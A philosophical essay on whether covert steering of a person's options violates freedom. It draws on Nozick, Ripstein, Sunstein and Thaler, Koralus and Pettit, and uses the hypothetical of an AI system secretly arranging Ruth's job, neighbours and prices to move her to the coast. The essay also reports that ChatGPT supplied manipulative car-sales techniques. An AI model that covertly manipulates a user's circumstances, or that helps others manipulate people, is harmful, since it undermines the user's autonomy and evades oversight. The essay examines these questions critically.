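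Nozick's own remedy, in a later chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, is a version of the Lockean proviso. John Locke held that anyone who claims unowned land must leave enough, and as good, for others. Nozick extends this into a general limit on ownership, under which nobody may acquire something, even by purchase, if that leaves others worse off than they would be if it were still free for anyone to use. The owner of the only water hole in a desert, for example, can't charge whatever he likes. The surrounded man could have walked away if the land around him were still unowned, so the enemy can't keep him in. But Nozick compares people's position with a world in which nobody owns anything, and he expects that world to be poor. Ruth, who has a salary and a supermarket, is far better off than she would be there, so she has no complaint under the proviso.

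### The hole in the bagel

Dominiak prefers an easement by necessity, a legal right to cross someone else's land when there is no other way to reach your own. He tries to show that libertarians contradict themselves if they think that whoever first works a piece of land gets an absolute right to keep others off it.

Block supplied the example that Dominiak develops. Someone owns a plot shaped like a bagel. Nobody owns the hole, and the only way to reach it is across the bagel. The contradiction takes a few steps:

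1. Nobody owns the hole, so an outsider has no duty to the bagel's owner to stay out of it.
2. The outsider does have a duty to stay off the bagel.
3. Anyone who stays off the bagel necessarily stays out of the hole.
4. A duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever that necessarily involves.
5. The outsider therefore has a duty to stay out of the hole, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning implies that a landlocked owner has both a right to enter his own land and a duty not to enter it. Dominiak concludes that the right to keep people off one's land can't be absolute.

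Block accepts an easement across the surrounding land when the land inside is unowned, but not when it has an owner. Kinsella replies with the example of an island divided into three strips, each with a different owner. The woman in the east invites the man in the west to visit. Under Block's rule, he would be trespassing if he crossed the middle strip to see her, but if she died and her land became unowned, he could cross to claim it. Block admits that this sounds awkward but stands by it.

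Dominiak's argument depends heavily on step 4, which logicians dispute because it gives strange results elsewhere. For instance, you can bandage an injured man only if there is one, so if you ought to bandage him, the rule seems to imply that there ought to be an injured man. A libertarian who rejected the rule could say that the outsider is free to be in the hole but has no lawful way of getting there. Kinsella says roughly this about the man in the west, that he has a right to visit but no means of doing so.

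Even if the argument works, it supports only a narrow easement, which covers entering and leaving and ends as soon as another way opens. Dominiak stresses that the landowner only has to stand aside and let the person cross. Frank van Dun, another libertarian whom he discusses, would go further and forbid owners to cut people off from any place where they are welcome. But someone who could arrange where a person was welcome could easily get around that rule.

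### Enemies, roads and bridges

Block (2025), in *Nozick on Geographical Regulations*, attacks Nozick's example directly. He argues that other rich people would probably rescue the victim, if only because a bully among them gives them all a bad name. He thinks a malicious tycoon is unlikely, since people get rich in a free market by serving their customers. He also says the victim would be in worse trouble if his enemy were a mayor or a police chief. These may be good reasons not to worry about being surrounded by a millionaire, but they are less reassuring about a system that has no near rivals, isn't malicious, and acts without anyone noticing.

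Block's remaining reply is that Nozick's example proves too much. A rich enemy could also make sure that nobody employed the man, lent him money or sold him food, so there is nothing special about land. Block says the enemy would "attack" anyone who helped, which is a crossing if it means violence but not if it means buying the helpful firm and changing its policy. Block offers this reply as a reason to dismiss the complaint about land. It seems at least as good a reason to take the complaint about jobs and food more seriously, especially because an easement across the surrounding land wouldn't oblige anyone on the other side to hire the man or sell him food.

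Ripstein answers the problem with public roads. As Zanitelli explains the argument, people normally depend on others' choices for some particular purpose, and nobody wrongs them by making their own choices. But if all land were private, people who owned none would need someone's permission even to stand still. They would depend on others for every purpose they might have, and Ripstein compares their legal position to that of a slave or serf. The state must therefore maintain public roads and, for the same reason, relieve poverty.

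Zanitelli argues that Ripstein introduces a second idea of freedom here. In the garage example, freedom is a legal status that you have as long as you control what is yours, however little that is. But the freedom that justifies roads and poor relief depends on your actual circumstances, so bad luck can destroy it even if nobody infringes your rights. Ripstein also says that relief needn't stop at what people need to survive. Zanitelli replies that relief would then have to go to people who depend on others for many valuable purposes, rather than for every purpose. Somebody would then have to judge which purposes are valuable.

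Whether Ruth is free depends on which kind of freedom is meant. She is legally free, because she needs no one's permission to go anywhere. But in practice the system can make almost anything she attempts go well or badly. If this dependence is the problem, Ripstein's argument for roads comes close to Philip Pettit's rival account of freedom, which holds that another's power over her options is enough to make her unfree.

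English judges considered a much milder version of the surrounded person's case in Bird v Jones (1845). Part of the footway on Hammersmith Bridge was closed off for people watching a regatta. Bird climbed into the enclosure and tried to walk through it. Two policemen stopped him, but told him he could go back and cross on the other side of the bridge. The majority held that this was not imprisonment. Mr Justice Coleridge wrote that a prison may be large or small, fixed or moveable, "but a boundary it must have", and blocking one direction doesn't make a boundary. Lord Denman dissented. He asked whether a man locked in a room was any less a prisoner because he might escape through a window, or by a route so indirect that the delay would harm his affairs.

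Even Denman was concerned with whether Bird could get where he was going, and nobody in the case had any interest in where he went instead.

### Four good roads

Suppose the enemy in Nozick's example relents, builds four good roads from the man's plot, and gives them to the public. He still owns most of what lies along them, and he knows the man's habits well. He arranges things so that, whichever road the man takes, the most attractive opportunity along it is a job at the enemy's shipping company. Other jobs exist, but they are further on or closed to applicants the day before.

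| Remedy | What happens once there are four roads |
| --- | --- |
| Access rights bought with the land | The man doesn't need them, since he can leave in four directions |
| The Lockean proviso | He is better off than he would be on open, unowned land |
| An easement by necessity | It lapses, because other ways out exist |
| Public roads | He has them |
| The law of false imprisonment | It doesn't apply, because nobody has confined him |

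Defenders of the view will say that this is how it should be, because everyone has to choose among places that other people built, and no one has a right to better ones.

But most of these writers, unlike Kinsella, are unwilling to tell the surrounded man that he is out of luck, so they have to admit that a series of lawful purchases can add up to a wrong even though none of them crossed his boundary. They therefore can't dismiss Ruth's complaint just because nobody crossed her boundary either. They also need to explain why the wrong disappears as soon as there is one way out. One practical reason is that it's usually easy to determine whether someone can leave, whereas assessing where the roads lead requires some idea of where people ought to be able to go. That is a good reason to give judges or machines a rule about exits, but a much weaker reason to think that the man with four roads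 has nothing to complain about.

### Does the line hold?

Wright attacks the distinction between means and context from both sides. One argument concerns threats. Ripstein says that a gunman who orders you to dance has decided your purposes for you. Kant, however, held that other people can force you to act but never to adopt an end. You dance to stay alive, which is your own end, and a prouder person might refuse. Wright concludes that the threat is wrong because of how it restricts your options. That brings threats uncomfortably close to changes of context, which also work by altering a person's options.

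Wright's other argument uses the milk example again. Ripstein distinguishes choosing from wishing. You can wish to walk on the moon and be home for dinner, but you can choose only what you believe to be within your power. Suppose you have chosen to buy milk at the local shop this evening. When somebody else takes the last quart, your money is no longer enough to achieve that end, and you can only wish for it. The other shopper did nothing wrong, but has still limited your capacity to choose which ends to pursue with your means, the same capacity that Ripstein says freedom protects.

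This applies to Ruth because what counts is what she believes she can do. The system showed her true reports about waiting lists. If they convinced her that she couldn't start training before she was forty, she could no longer choose to become a nurse in her thirties, even though the school would have treated her fairly.

Wright considers several possible Kantian replies. One is that your end was simply to get milk, which you can still do tomorrow or at another shop. Wright answers that if your end was that broad, the other shopper didn't frustrate it, so the example no longer shows that frustrating people's purposes is harmless. Another reply is that you keep your capacity to choose because you could have chosen the milk if it had been there. But in that sense you could also choose to walk on the moon if you had a rocket, so choosing would no longer differ from wishing.

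A better answer is that freedom covers only the means and conditions you are entitled to, and you weren't entitled to find milk on the shelf. This fits most people's reactions to the example. It also explains why they might react differently if the shop were the only source of fresh food for miles, since you might then have some claim on its stock. But this answer depends on a prior account of who is entitled to what.

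Valentini, in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, thinks this is fatal to Ripstein's larger project of deriving all other rights from the right to freedom. For Ripstein, freedom means using your own means for your own purposes, and your own means are the ones you have a right to. The right to freedom is therefore a right to use whatever you have a right to use, which doesn't help anyone work out what that is. When Ripstein says that a rival shopkeeper who takes your customers hasn't wronged you, he assumes that people are entitled to whatever they gain in a free market, which many theories of justice deny. The definition also has odd consequences. For example, a criminal who is justly imprisoned has lost no freedom. Dominiak notes that G. A. Cohen found the same circularity in Nozick, who defines justice by the absence of coercion and then defines freedom by the absence of rights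 violations.

A Kantian can reply that the circle is harmless, because freedom and the system of rights come into being together. Zanitelli describes Ripstein's legal freedom as something people can have only under a system of private law. On this reading, freedom is a test the system has to pass, not an earlier condition from which property rights are deduced. The system may limit what one person does with their means only to make room for the same freedom in others, never just because the limit would be useful. Several systems could pass this test. The reply also has a fixed starting point, since each person's right to their own body doesn't depend on any property law.

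Wright grants that the body limits the circle somewhat, but points out that a society in which people owned nothing except their bodies would also pass the test. So we can't use the test to determine which further rights people have, including whether Ruth has a claim that nobody manage her surroundings towards a goal of their own. Somebody who says that she has no such claim may be right, but they need an argument that doesn't already assume she has none.

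The boundaries that Critch and Dalrymple describe avoid the circularity, because an observer is supposed to find them in the pattern of causes and effects without knowing what anyone is entitled to. But this means they can't show who is entitled to what. An observer could find Ruth's boundary, but whether she has any claim on what lies beyond it is a further moral question.

Valentini would repair Ripstein's theory by separating what freedom is from how much of it each person should have. People would then have a right to a certain amount of freedom, so we would need a way to measure it. She asks whether to count only how many options a person has or also consider how good they are. If only the number matters, the system may have made Ruth freer, since it brought her a job offer and an invitation she wouldn't otherwise have had, and the nursing school stayed open to her.

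## The view that arranging choices respects freedom while options stay open

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, would ask whether Ruth's options stayed open, how hard they were to take, and whether the steering did her any good. They call their position libertarian paternalism. They count a policy as paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices to make those people better off, and as libertarian if people remain free to opt out. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) places the position between antipaternalism and coercive paternalism, whose supporters think evidence of human error strengthens the case for mandates and bans.

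### Why somebody has to choose

Thaler and Sunstein argue that people often make choices they would change if they had full information, unlimited powers of thought and no weakness of will. In one study they describe, employees compared three retirement portfolios labelled only A, B and C. One was the employee's own, and the other two copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. If people gain so little from choosing for themselves, an employer who sets a sensible default doesn't take much away from them.

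They also argue that somebody often has to influence the choice anyway. The cafeteria director may not be able to keep her own views out of it by giving customers what they would have chosen without her, because if they tend to take whatever comes first, there may be no such choice to copy. Sunstein and Thaler cite a study that asked people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying on the road. The researchers showed some people a starting figure of £25 and others £75, hoping that the figure would make little difference. For one reduction in risk, the first group would pay at most £149, while the second would pay at least £232. A planner who wanted to respect these people's own valuation would have trouble finding one. Forcing everyone to decide isn't neutral either, because some employees would rather not choose a pension at all.

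Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disputes the claim that choice architecture is inevitable. Sunstein's 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence* uses the term so broadly that it covers a sunny day, a steep hill and a romantic moon. Koralus compares this to calling uncharted rainforest "garden architecture". Many old cities grew without an overall plan, and he sees little point in describing them as if somebody had designed them. He adds that the wording of many choices makes little difference to what people pick.

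He is right that unplanned settings exist, but the cafeteria director still has to put the dishes in some order. The argument from inevitability works for her, though only for the features she has to settle anyway. It doesn't cover the system's finding a tenant for the flat next to Ruth's, because somebody was going to live there whether or not the system was involved.

### The conditions

Someone who arranges other people's choices has to meet three conditions to count as a libertarian paternalist:

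1. The arranger aims to make the people affected better off.
2. The arranger doesn't block any of their choices.
3. People can easily avoid the option that the arranger favours.

The third condition is a matter of degree. Sunstein and Thaler give the example of a law requiring seat belts. A determined driver can always go without one and pay the fine, so even a ban in practice sets a high price for disobeying. The law becomes more libertarian as the expected fine falls towards zero. Sunstein and Thaler would also let an employer require a waiting period, and perhaps a talk with an adviser, before an employee could leave a savings plan. A planner who felt very sure of what was good for people could impose "real costs" on those who refused and still count as libertarian, although the version they defend generally keeps refusal easy.

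The second condition is weaker than it sounds, because it only requires planners to keep open the options in a set they have put together, and they needn't include bad ones. When Sweden partly privatised its pensions, it let people choose among more than 450 funds, and the fund with the largest market share invested mainly in internet stocks. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that so many options help people who can't predict how each would affect their retirement. Hotels let guests choose whether to have a smoking room but not how hard the mattress is, since most people can sleep on an average mattress.

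Sunstein and Thaler rely heavily on the right to opt out. They think it adequately accommodates autonomy, and they say it would be "fanatical" to let autonomy override all other considerations in the cases they discuss. To people who distrust planners, they admit that planners make mistakes and give in to pressure from interest groups, but argue that a bad plan does less damage when people can easily opt out.

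### Choice engines

Nudging a whole population may influence the wrong people. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, cites research on graphic warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels had less effect on people with self-control problems, whom they were supposed to help, than on other people. On average, people would have paid about a dollar not to see the labels. A policy like this could improve average behaviour and still leave people worse off overall.

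His solution is to fit the advice to the person. A "choice engine" collects information about people and their preferences, then recommends a choice. Someone buying a laptop might want it to cost less than $1,200, weigh less than three pounds and run for eight hours. The engine can also try to correct mistakes. Suppose a car costs $800 more than its rival but would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years. The engine could rank it "best" for a buyer who would otherwise look only at the sticker price, and still show the alternatives on request.

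Some engines would do more than recommend. For pensions, a moderately paternalistic engine might require employees to confirm their choice or click several times before they could pick a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic one might block every plan except the one it rated best, which would violate the second condition. Sunstein has no general objection to mandates when the benefits are large enough, but he wants a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things.

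He also worries about who will run these engines. When he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it listed ten techniques, including false urgency and an extended test drive that would make the car hard to give back. He wants the law to restrict hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than others on offer.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, defends choice engines on liberal grounds. He starts from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who argued for freedom of choice partly because individuals know things about their own situations that outsiders don't. An engine that adapts to each person could help with missing information and bias while leaving the decision to them. He concedes that illiberal AI already exists, and again asks for legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

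Brendan McCord, in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, thinks this defence weakens the case for freedom. If people should choose for themselves because they know best, they have less reason to do so once a machine knows better. McCord prefers another of Mill's arguments, that people develop their judgement by using it, as they do their muscles. Somebody who accepted a machine's advice on every important decision for ten years could still opt out at any time, but might no longer be able to judge when to. The machine's advice would also look increasingly better than their own judgement, giving them more reason to rely on it.

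The essay cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse in exams taken without it. That is a reason to worry about skills people don't practise, though passing an exam is different from knowing what you want in life. Delegating some choices may also leave more attention for others. Sunstein and Thaler mention that one of them enjoys reading a wine list and the other can hardly bear it, and it would be odd to say that the second loses freedom by asking the waiter. McCord's worry is much more serious if the same engine advises on wine, medical treatment and careers.

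McCord also asks who decides whether something is a bias or a preference. Ruth has meant for years to retrain as a nurse and hasn't applied. An engine could classify this as a bias, with Ruth giving too much weight to the trouble of applying now and too little to the career she would have later, or as a preference, because she doesn't much want to be a nurse. Both explanations fit her behaviour but call for opposite advice, and Ruth herself may not know which is right.

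### Does a nudge give people reasons?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that keeping options open isn't enough to protect autonomy, which also requires control over one's own evaluations and deliberation. Someone who gives you an argument for choosing a dish leaves that control with you. But if they put the dish first because you tend to take the first one, your choice partly reflects their tactics and not just your own view of the food.

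The philosopher Neil Levy has replied that many nudges do give people reasons. An employer who makes a pension plan the default is implicitly recommending it, and an employee who knows little about pensions has good reason to take the recommendation seriously. On this account, employees who follow the default are responding to evidence, much as they would if a knowledgeable friend had suggested the plan.

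Sunstein and Thaler had offered a similar explanation for why defaults are powerful, that people take them as a sign of what sensible or well-informed people do. But they also suggested inertia, since people forget to fill in forms or put it off. They said their argument didn't depend much on which explanation was right. Levy's defence does, because an employee who follows the default as advice is using her judgement, whereas one who has lost the form isn't. The defence therefore covers some defaults better than others. It also depends on the recommendation being sincere, because an employer who earned a commission on the default plan would be giving employees misleading evidence.

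Little of this disagreement bears on Ruth. The system timed the job offer for the evening of a bad day, the sort of tactic Hausman and Welch have in mind. But most of what she encountered, such as the waiting lists and her friend's invitation, gave her reasons in the ordinary sense. She could have weighed everything carefully and still ended up where the system was steering her, because it had chosen which reasons she would come across.

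### Whether people can really refuse

In *Taking Liberties* (2012), Riccardo Rebonato distinguishes between being able to reverse a choice in principle and in practice. If a default works because people don't get round to changing it, whoever set it is relying on them not to use the freedom that is supposed to make it acceptable. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff likewise argued in 2012 that libertarian paternalism can limit people's liberty without taking any option away.

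Sunstein and Thaler suggest that a planner who doesn't know which default is better for people might pick the one that fewer people reject. They imagine that 10% of drivers opt out when the law presumes that they are willing to donate their organs, and that 30% opt in when they have to say so. Sunstein and Thaler take this as a reason to prefer the first rule, because fewer people act against it. But if no driver would both opt out under the first rule and opt in under the second, 60% would go along with whichever rule they were given. The planner can learn very little about what these drivers want from their failure to object.

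In 2013, the bioethicist Yashar Saghai proposed a stricter test, under which an influence preserves freedom of choice only if people can easily resist it. They must be able to notice the pressure and hold back the inclination it triggers, and nothing in their circumstances should make either hard. The test rules out some influences that leave every option in place, such as a default whose opt-out form arrives in the middle of a family emergency. It doesn't require people to actually refuse, so a default that nearly everyone accepts can still pass.

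That is a reasonable answer to Rebonato for single influences. A diner can notice that the fruit is at eye level, feel inclined to take it, and walk on to the cake. Ruth could also have noticed that she was in a bad mood when the job offer came, and slept on it. She would have had much more trouble noticing that the job offer, the neighbour and the train timetable belonged to one plan. Each influence was easy to resist, but this doesn't mean she could easily resist all of them together.

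### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus thinks that life is becoming too complicated for people to do without help from AI, and he accepts that they need some defaults because nobody can think about everything. He objects to AI systems that nudge each person separately towards ends somebody else has chosen.

One of his reasons is that personalised nudges are harder for the public to scrutinise. If a government puts the same warning on every bottle, people can compare their reactions and campaign against it, but they lack that shared experience if an AI system shows the warning to only some of them. He expects that a general notice saying that your AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. He also argues that many personalised nudges make sense only if somebody other than the user has significant control over the assistant, because few people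 would pay for one that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked.

Another reason is that people and societies need to keep learning. Employees with a guaranteed final-salary pension could sensibly leave retirement saving to their employer, but that habit served employees badly when such pensions became less common. Automatic enrolment may help them now, but it also gives them less practice in thinking about their savings, and circumstances could change again. A system that chooses which options to show using one model of the world may never show people the alternatives that would reveal the model's mistakes.

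Koralus wants AI agents to behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the important questions but doesn't push them towards a particular answer. His standard is "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which considering further relevant questions wouldn't change your judgement. Suppose you are in a hurry and order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as you would have done after long reflection. If a large sign about the most popular dishes makes you afraid of missing out, you may order something you wouldn't have chosen if you had stopped to think. The sign hasn't removed any options or made the fish harder to order, so it could satisfy the second and third conditions, but it has made your quick way of choosing less reliable.

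Koralus recognises that questions can steer people too. An assistant could push Ruth towards the coast by asking how many more years she was prepared to wait for a nursing place, or towards staying by asking what she would miss about her town. Koralus therefore requires the agent to seek the truth itself and to support the user's own inquiry. He also wants users to control their agents and to be able to choose among competing ones. These requirements seem to protect the user's freedom more than the use of questions does.

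Even an ideal tutor would only help Ruth think about what she encountered. It might prompt her to ask why so many things in her life had lately pointed towards the sea, but it would have no influence over who moved in next door.

### Ruth and the conditions

Suppose the system aimed to improve Ruth's welfare and was right that she would be happier in the port town. That satisfies the first condition. It blocked none of her options, since the nursing schools stayed open to her and she could have declined the job in a two-line email. Its changes to shop prices weren't nudges in the strict sense, but they didn't take away any of her choices. Under libertarian paternalism, she seems to have little to complain about, except perhaps that nobody told her what the system was doing.

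The conditions fit the cafeteria. If a diner refuses the fruit, the director does nothing further, and customers who dislike the whole arrangement can eat somewhere else. Sunstein and Thaler mention that competition limits what a director can get away with. But when Ruth turns down the shipping company, she goes back to a life that the same system has been arranging.

Suppose Ruth would move only for a life she rated at least two points higher than her present one, on a scale of ten. She rates her present life at six and life with the job on the coast at seven, so she stays. The system could improve the job until she rated that life at eight. Or it could leave the job unchanged and lower her present life to five, for example by helping a colleague she likes find work elsewhere. She would then accept the offer she had refused. She could still decline it with a two-line email, but the life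 she kept by declining would be worse than before.

The third condition covers how hard it is to opt out, but not what people are left with when they do. The system could even steer Ruth by adding to her options. One technique in the ChatGPT guide that Sunstein reproduces is to show buyers a less attractive car that costs slightly more than the target, so that the target looks like good value. The system could likewise get Ruth a second genuine offer from a worse shipping company. She would then have more options than before, and could easily refuse any of them.

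Her refusal might also suit the system. Suppose she turns down both companies and finally applies to train as a nurse, as she always wanted. If the system has arranged for the most attractive course to be in the port town, she will still move to the coast.

Defenders of the view can reply that almost everyone who refuses an offer returns to circumstances that other people have made. An employee who opts out of a pension plan, for example, keeps a salary that the same employer sets. That's true, but employers don't usually adjust salaries to make people regret opting out, and an employee can look for another job. It seems to matter whether the architect's wish that you accept affects what you get if you refuse.

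The argument from inevitability doesn't justify that kind of dependence. Somebody has to arrange the dishes, write the train timetable and rent out the flat, but one planner with one aim doesn't have to do all three. In old cities like those Koralus describes, people influenced where others could walk without anyone controlling where those others ended up.

This also makes the right to opt out a weaker protection against bad planners. Customers can defeat a corrupt cafeteria manager's plan to promote terrible food by refusing the food. But if Ruth's system has a bad goal, it uses her refusal to work out what to change before it tries again.

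*Self++* (2026), a design proposal for AI assistants in virtual and augmented reality, would let users weaken the assistant's nudges or opt out of them, and would require their consent for high-stakes nudges. With controls like these, Ruth could refuse the steering as well as the job. But she would have to know that the system was steering her, and opting out would have to stop it from arranging the alternatives she fell back on as well as the options it offered her.

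## The view that power over a person's options is itself a loss of freedom

A switch that turns off the steering protects Ruth only as long as the system obeys it. If the system could ignore the switch but chooses not to, she depends on its goodwill for that protection too. Philosophers in the republican tradition (which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party) think this dependence makes her unfree, even if the system never steers her.

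*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) starts from the Roman contrast between a slave and a free person. A slave with an easygoing master might do as he pleased all day, but only with his master's permission. Republicans call this domination because his master has the power to interfere at will.

On Pettit's account, someone interferes with your choice if they remove one of your options, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it to you, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Someone can remove an option without force, for example by setting a meeting's agenda and keeping a proposal off it. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty to it. If your employer will sack you for criticising the government, you no longer have the option of criticising it and keeping your job. Misrepresentation includes lying about an option and manipulating how you understand it.

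An employer who can sack people for their opinions may still let everyone speak freely at election time. The staff can then say what they like, but only because the employer allows it.

### Doors and doorkeepers

Pettit defends this view against two rival theories in *The instability of freedom as noninterference* (2011), using an image of doors. Thomas Hobbes held that you are free if the door you want to go through is open. Suppose there are three doors, only the first is open, and you want the second. By Hobbes's standard you are unfree, but you could become free by coming to want the first. *Freedom*, a plain account of the argument from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, mentions a prisoner who adapts his wishes to the warden's. By the same standard, he would become free while still locked up.

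The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought it absurd that you could gain freedom by adjusting your wishes, so he concluded that every door must be open, including the ones you don't want. Pettit turns the same kind of argument on Berlin. In his example, a doorkeeper can lock any of three doors whenever he likes, and he usually locks the second. You laugh at his jokes and bring him cake until he leaves them all open. By Berlin's standard, you have now made yourself free. But if it is absurd to gain freedom by adjusting your wishes, it seems just as absurd to gain it by ingratiating yourself. So Pettit thinks freedom requires both that the doors are open and that nobody has the power to close them.

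The first argument applies directly to Ruth, because the system got the outcome it wanted by changing which option she preferred. The second applies less directly, since she can't flatter a system she doesn't know about. But suppose she had always dreamed of a desk job by the sea. The system would have had no reason to arrange anything, and all her options would have stayed open because her wishes happened to match what the system wanted.

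### Did the system interfere with Ruth?

It's hard to say whether the system did anything on Pettit's list. Much of what it did added to her options, which isn't on the list. But when it helped a colleague she liked to find work elsewhere, it arguably replaced one of her options, staying, with a worse one. Showing her a selection of true reports might also count as manipulating her understanding of nursing.

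Pettit also treats two versions of an option as the same option if they differ only in ways that don't matter to the chooser and wouldn't normally count as mattering. His example is sending your opinion to a newspaper by letter or by email. By that test, changing the order in which Ruth sees two evening classes replaces neither class. Yet details that people don't care about are among the most useful for steering their choices.

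A system that can arrange all these things could also lose Ruth's nursing application or get her sacked. Because it can interfere at will, republicans would say it dominates her, whether or not anything it has done so far counts as interference. She can be dominated without knowing it. Pettit says that someone who later discovers they were in another's power will recognise that they were badly placed at the time. The powerful party, however, must know what it can do, and Ruth's system does.

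This view explains why Ruth is unfree, but not what was wrong with steering her. An equally powerful system that had left her alone to become a nurse would have dominated her just as much. Anyone who thinks she has more to complain about when she is steered must also object to how the system used its power.

On this view, her case does differ from the cafeteria. Pettit objects mainly to power over what he calls basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to run one's own affairs. He considers people secure enough in these when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and few diners have reason to fear the person who decides where to put the cake.

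### The pit and the island

Power over someone's options also matters because whoever holds it can change those options. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), asks what circumstances a person needs to be part author of their own life. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, lists three conditions: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

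Raz illustrates the second condition with two examples. A man has fallen into a pit and can't get out. He has enough food and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but all his choices are trivial. A woman lives on a small island where a fierce animal is always hunting her. Any choice could kill her if she gets it wrong, and she can think about nothing else. Neither person is autonomous. An adequate range, as Burra explains, includes both small choices and ones with lasting consequences, such as friends and careers. It is varied enough for people to use the capacities they have an innate drive to use, and it leaves them more than one option that lets them go on with the life they have.

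This partly answers Valentini's question about whether to count options or judge their quality, because the man in the pit could list thousands of things he is free to do and still be no better off.

Ruth's range of options seems adequate. She can choose among careers, towns and friends, and nothing is hunting her. Keeping her range adequate would also help a system keep its power unnoticed. Under Raz's theory, her complaint would therefore have to rest on the third condition. Raz holds that if two people face identical choices, one through natural causes and the other through someone's deliberate interference, the interference always invades autonomy, while the natural causes need not. Interference can invade autonomy without reducing anyone's options, as manipulation often does. But unlike Pettit, Raz requires that someone actually coerced or manipulated her, and arranging true reports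 and genuine offers isn't obviously manipulation.

### Coercive control

At least one legal system already treats control over a person's daily life as a crime. The idea owes much to Evan Stark, an American sociologist who wrote about domestic abuse and in 2007 called coercive control a "liberty crime". *Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer, 2020) connects that phrase with long-running abuse that isn't exclusively physical and can pervade a person's daily life. In a passage quoted in *A Practical Guide to Coercive Control for Legal Practitioners and Victims* (Horman, 2019), Stark says that coercive control targets the victim's autonomy, liberty and social supports. This damages the capacity for independent decisions, which the victim needs in order to resist or escape.

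Stark drafted the two central parts of the working definition of domestic abuse that the British government adopted in 2012, according to *The Serious Crime Act 2015, s 76* (Wiener, 2022). Controlling behaviour consists of acts designed to make a person subordinate or dependent by isolating them from support, exploiting their resources, taking away what they need for independence and escape, and regulating their everyday behaviour. Coercive behaviour consists of assaults, threats, humiliation, intimidation or other abuse used to harm, punish or frighten the victim. A husband who keeps his wife's wages, turns away her friends and decides when she may use the car could meet the first description without using physical violence.

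Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to repeatedly or continuously control or coerce a partner, former partner or relative. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the offender must know, or ought to know, that it will. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. At first, the offence covered relatives and former partners only if they lived together, but a 2021 amendment removed that requirement, as the government explains in *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance*. The law covers threats and violence as well as other behaviour.

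| Element | Does it involve threats or violence? |
| --- | --- |
| Controlling behaviour (2012 definition) | Not necessarily: isolation, dependence and regulation of daily life are enough |
| Coercive behaviour (2012 definition) | Usually, though it also includes humiliation and other abuse |
| Serious effect, first kind | Yes: the victim fears violence on at least two occasions |
| Serious effect, second kind | No: serious alarm or distress substantially harms the victim's day-to-day activities |
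| Defence of acting reasonably in what one believes to be the victim's best interests | Unavailable for behaviour that makes the victim fear violence |

A court can therefore convict someone who neither hit nor threatened anybody, and it can judge a pattern of behaviour as a whole. Wiener cites a review of the first 107 cases, which found no noticeable problem with proving the date, time and place of each act. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to complain about a series of acts that each look harmless.

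Still, the law is weaker evidence for the republican view than it first appears. Wiener criticises ministers for assuming that coercive control is non-violent by definition. The survivors she interviewed described both physical violence and other forms of control, and she thinks control without physical violence is possible but unusual. So in many cases, isolation and rules about money may work partly because the victim expects violence if she disobeys. The Act also leaves "controlling or coercive" undefined, and *Defining control in law* describes the courts' attempts to make up for this as difficult and confusing.

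Ruth would have no case under English law, because the system isn't her partner or relative and nothing it did caused her alarm or distress. Wiener objects to defining the offence by the victim's response, and prefers Scotland's Domestic Abuse Act of 2018, which she says avoids this mistake. Her objection would be especially strong for someone like Ruth, since a controller who hides well enough causes no distress. English law also punishes people for using power, not for having it, and sometimes excuses a controller who means well. A republican would say that the well-meaning controller still dominates his partner, even if he shouldn't go to prison.

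### The probability objection

Critics of Pettit ask why power should matter if its holder will almost certainly never use it. *Being Free, Feeling Free* summarises their objection that freedom depends on how probable interference is, and that the mere possibility of interference doesn't make anyone unfree.

Two of these critics, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that a person is free to do anything they aren't physically prevented from doing. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, explains how they can still say that a mugger reduces your freedom. If he threatens to stab you unless you hand over your wallet, you are still free to keep it and free to avoid being stabbed, but he has taken away your freedom to do both together.

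They can answer the flattery argument in the same way. If you have to bring the doorkeeper cake, you can no longer both use the second door and keep the cake. Flattery may get you through the door, but you are still less free than you would be without him.

That answer is fair, and it weakens the second argument considerably. The main disagreement is about a doorkeeper who wants nothing from you and almost certainly won't lock any doors.

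These critics could also find some loss of freedom in Ruth's case. Once the system helped her colleague leave, Ruth could no longer both refuse the coast and keep her colleague. If the system had only improved the job offer until she accepted, she would have lost nothing by their standard. Garnett himself thinks prevention can't account for everything, because coercion sometimes controls people without preventing them from doing anything. He thinks a theory of freedom should include both prevention and control.

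Suppose that in one town the system has the power to block Ruth from nursing, but there is only one chance in a thousand that it will. In another town nobody has such power yet, but there is one chance in ten that somebody will acquire it and block her. By the probability standard, she is freer in the first town. Pettit grants that probability is a reason for concern in both towns, but says Ruth has a separate reason for concern in the first, because there she is actually in something's power. Republicans also care about the risk in the second town. Frank Lovett and Pettit argue in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that a society should make it as probable as possible that people are free from domination.

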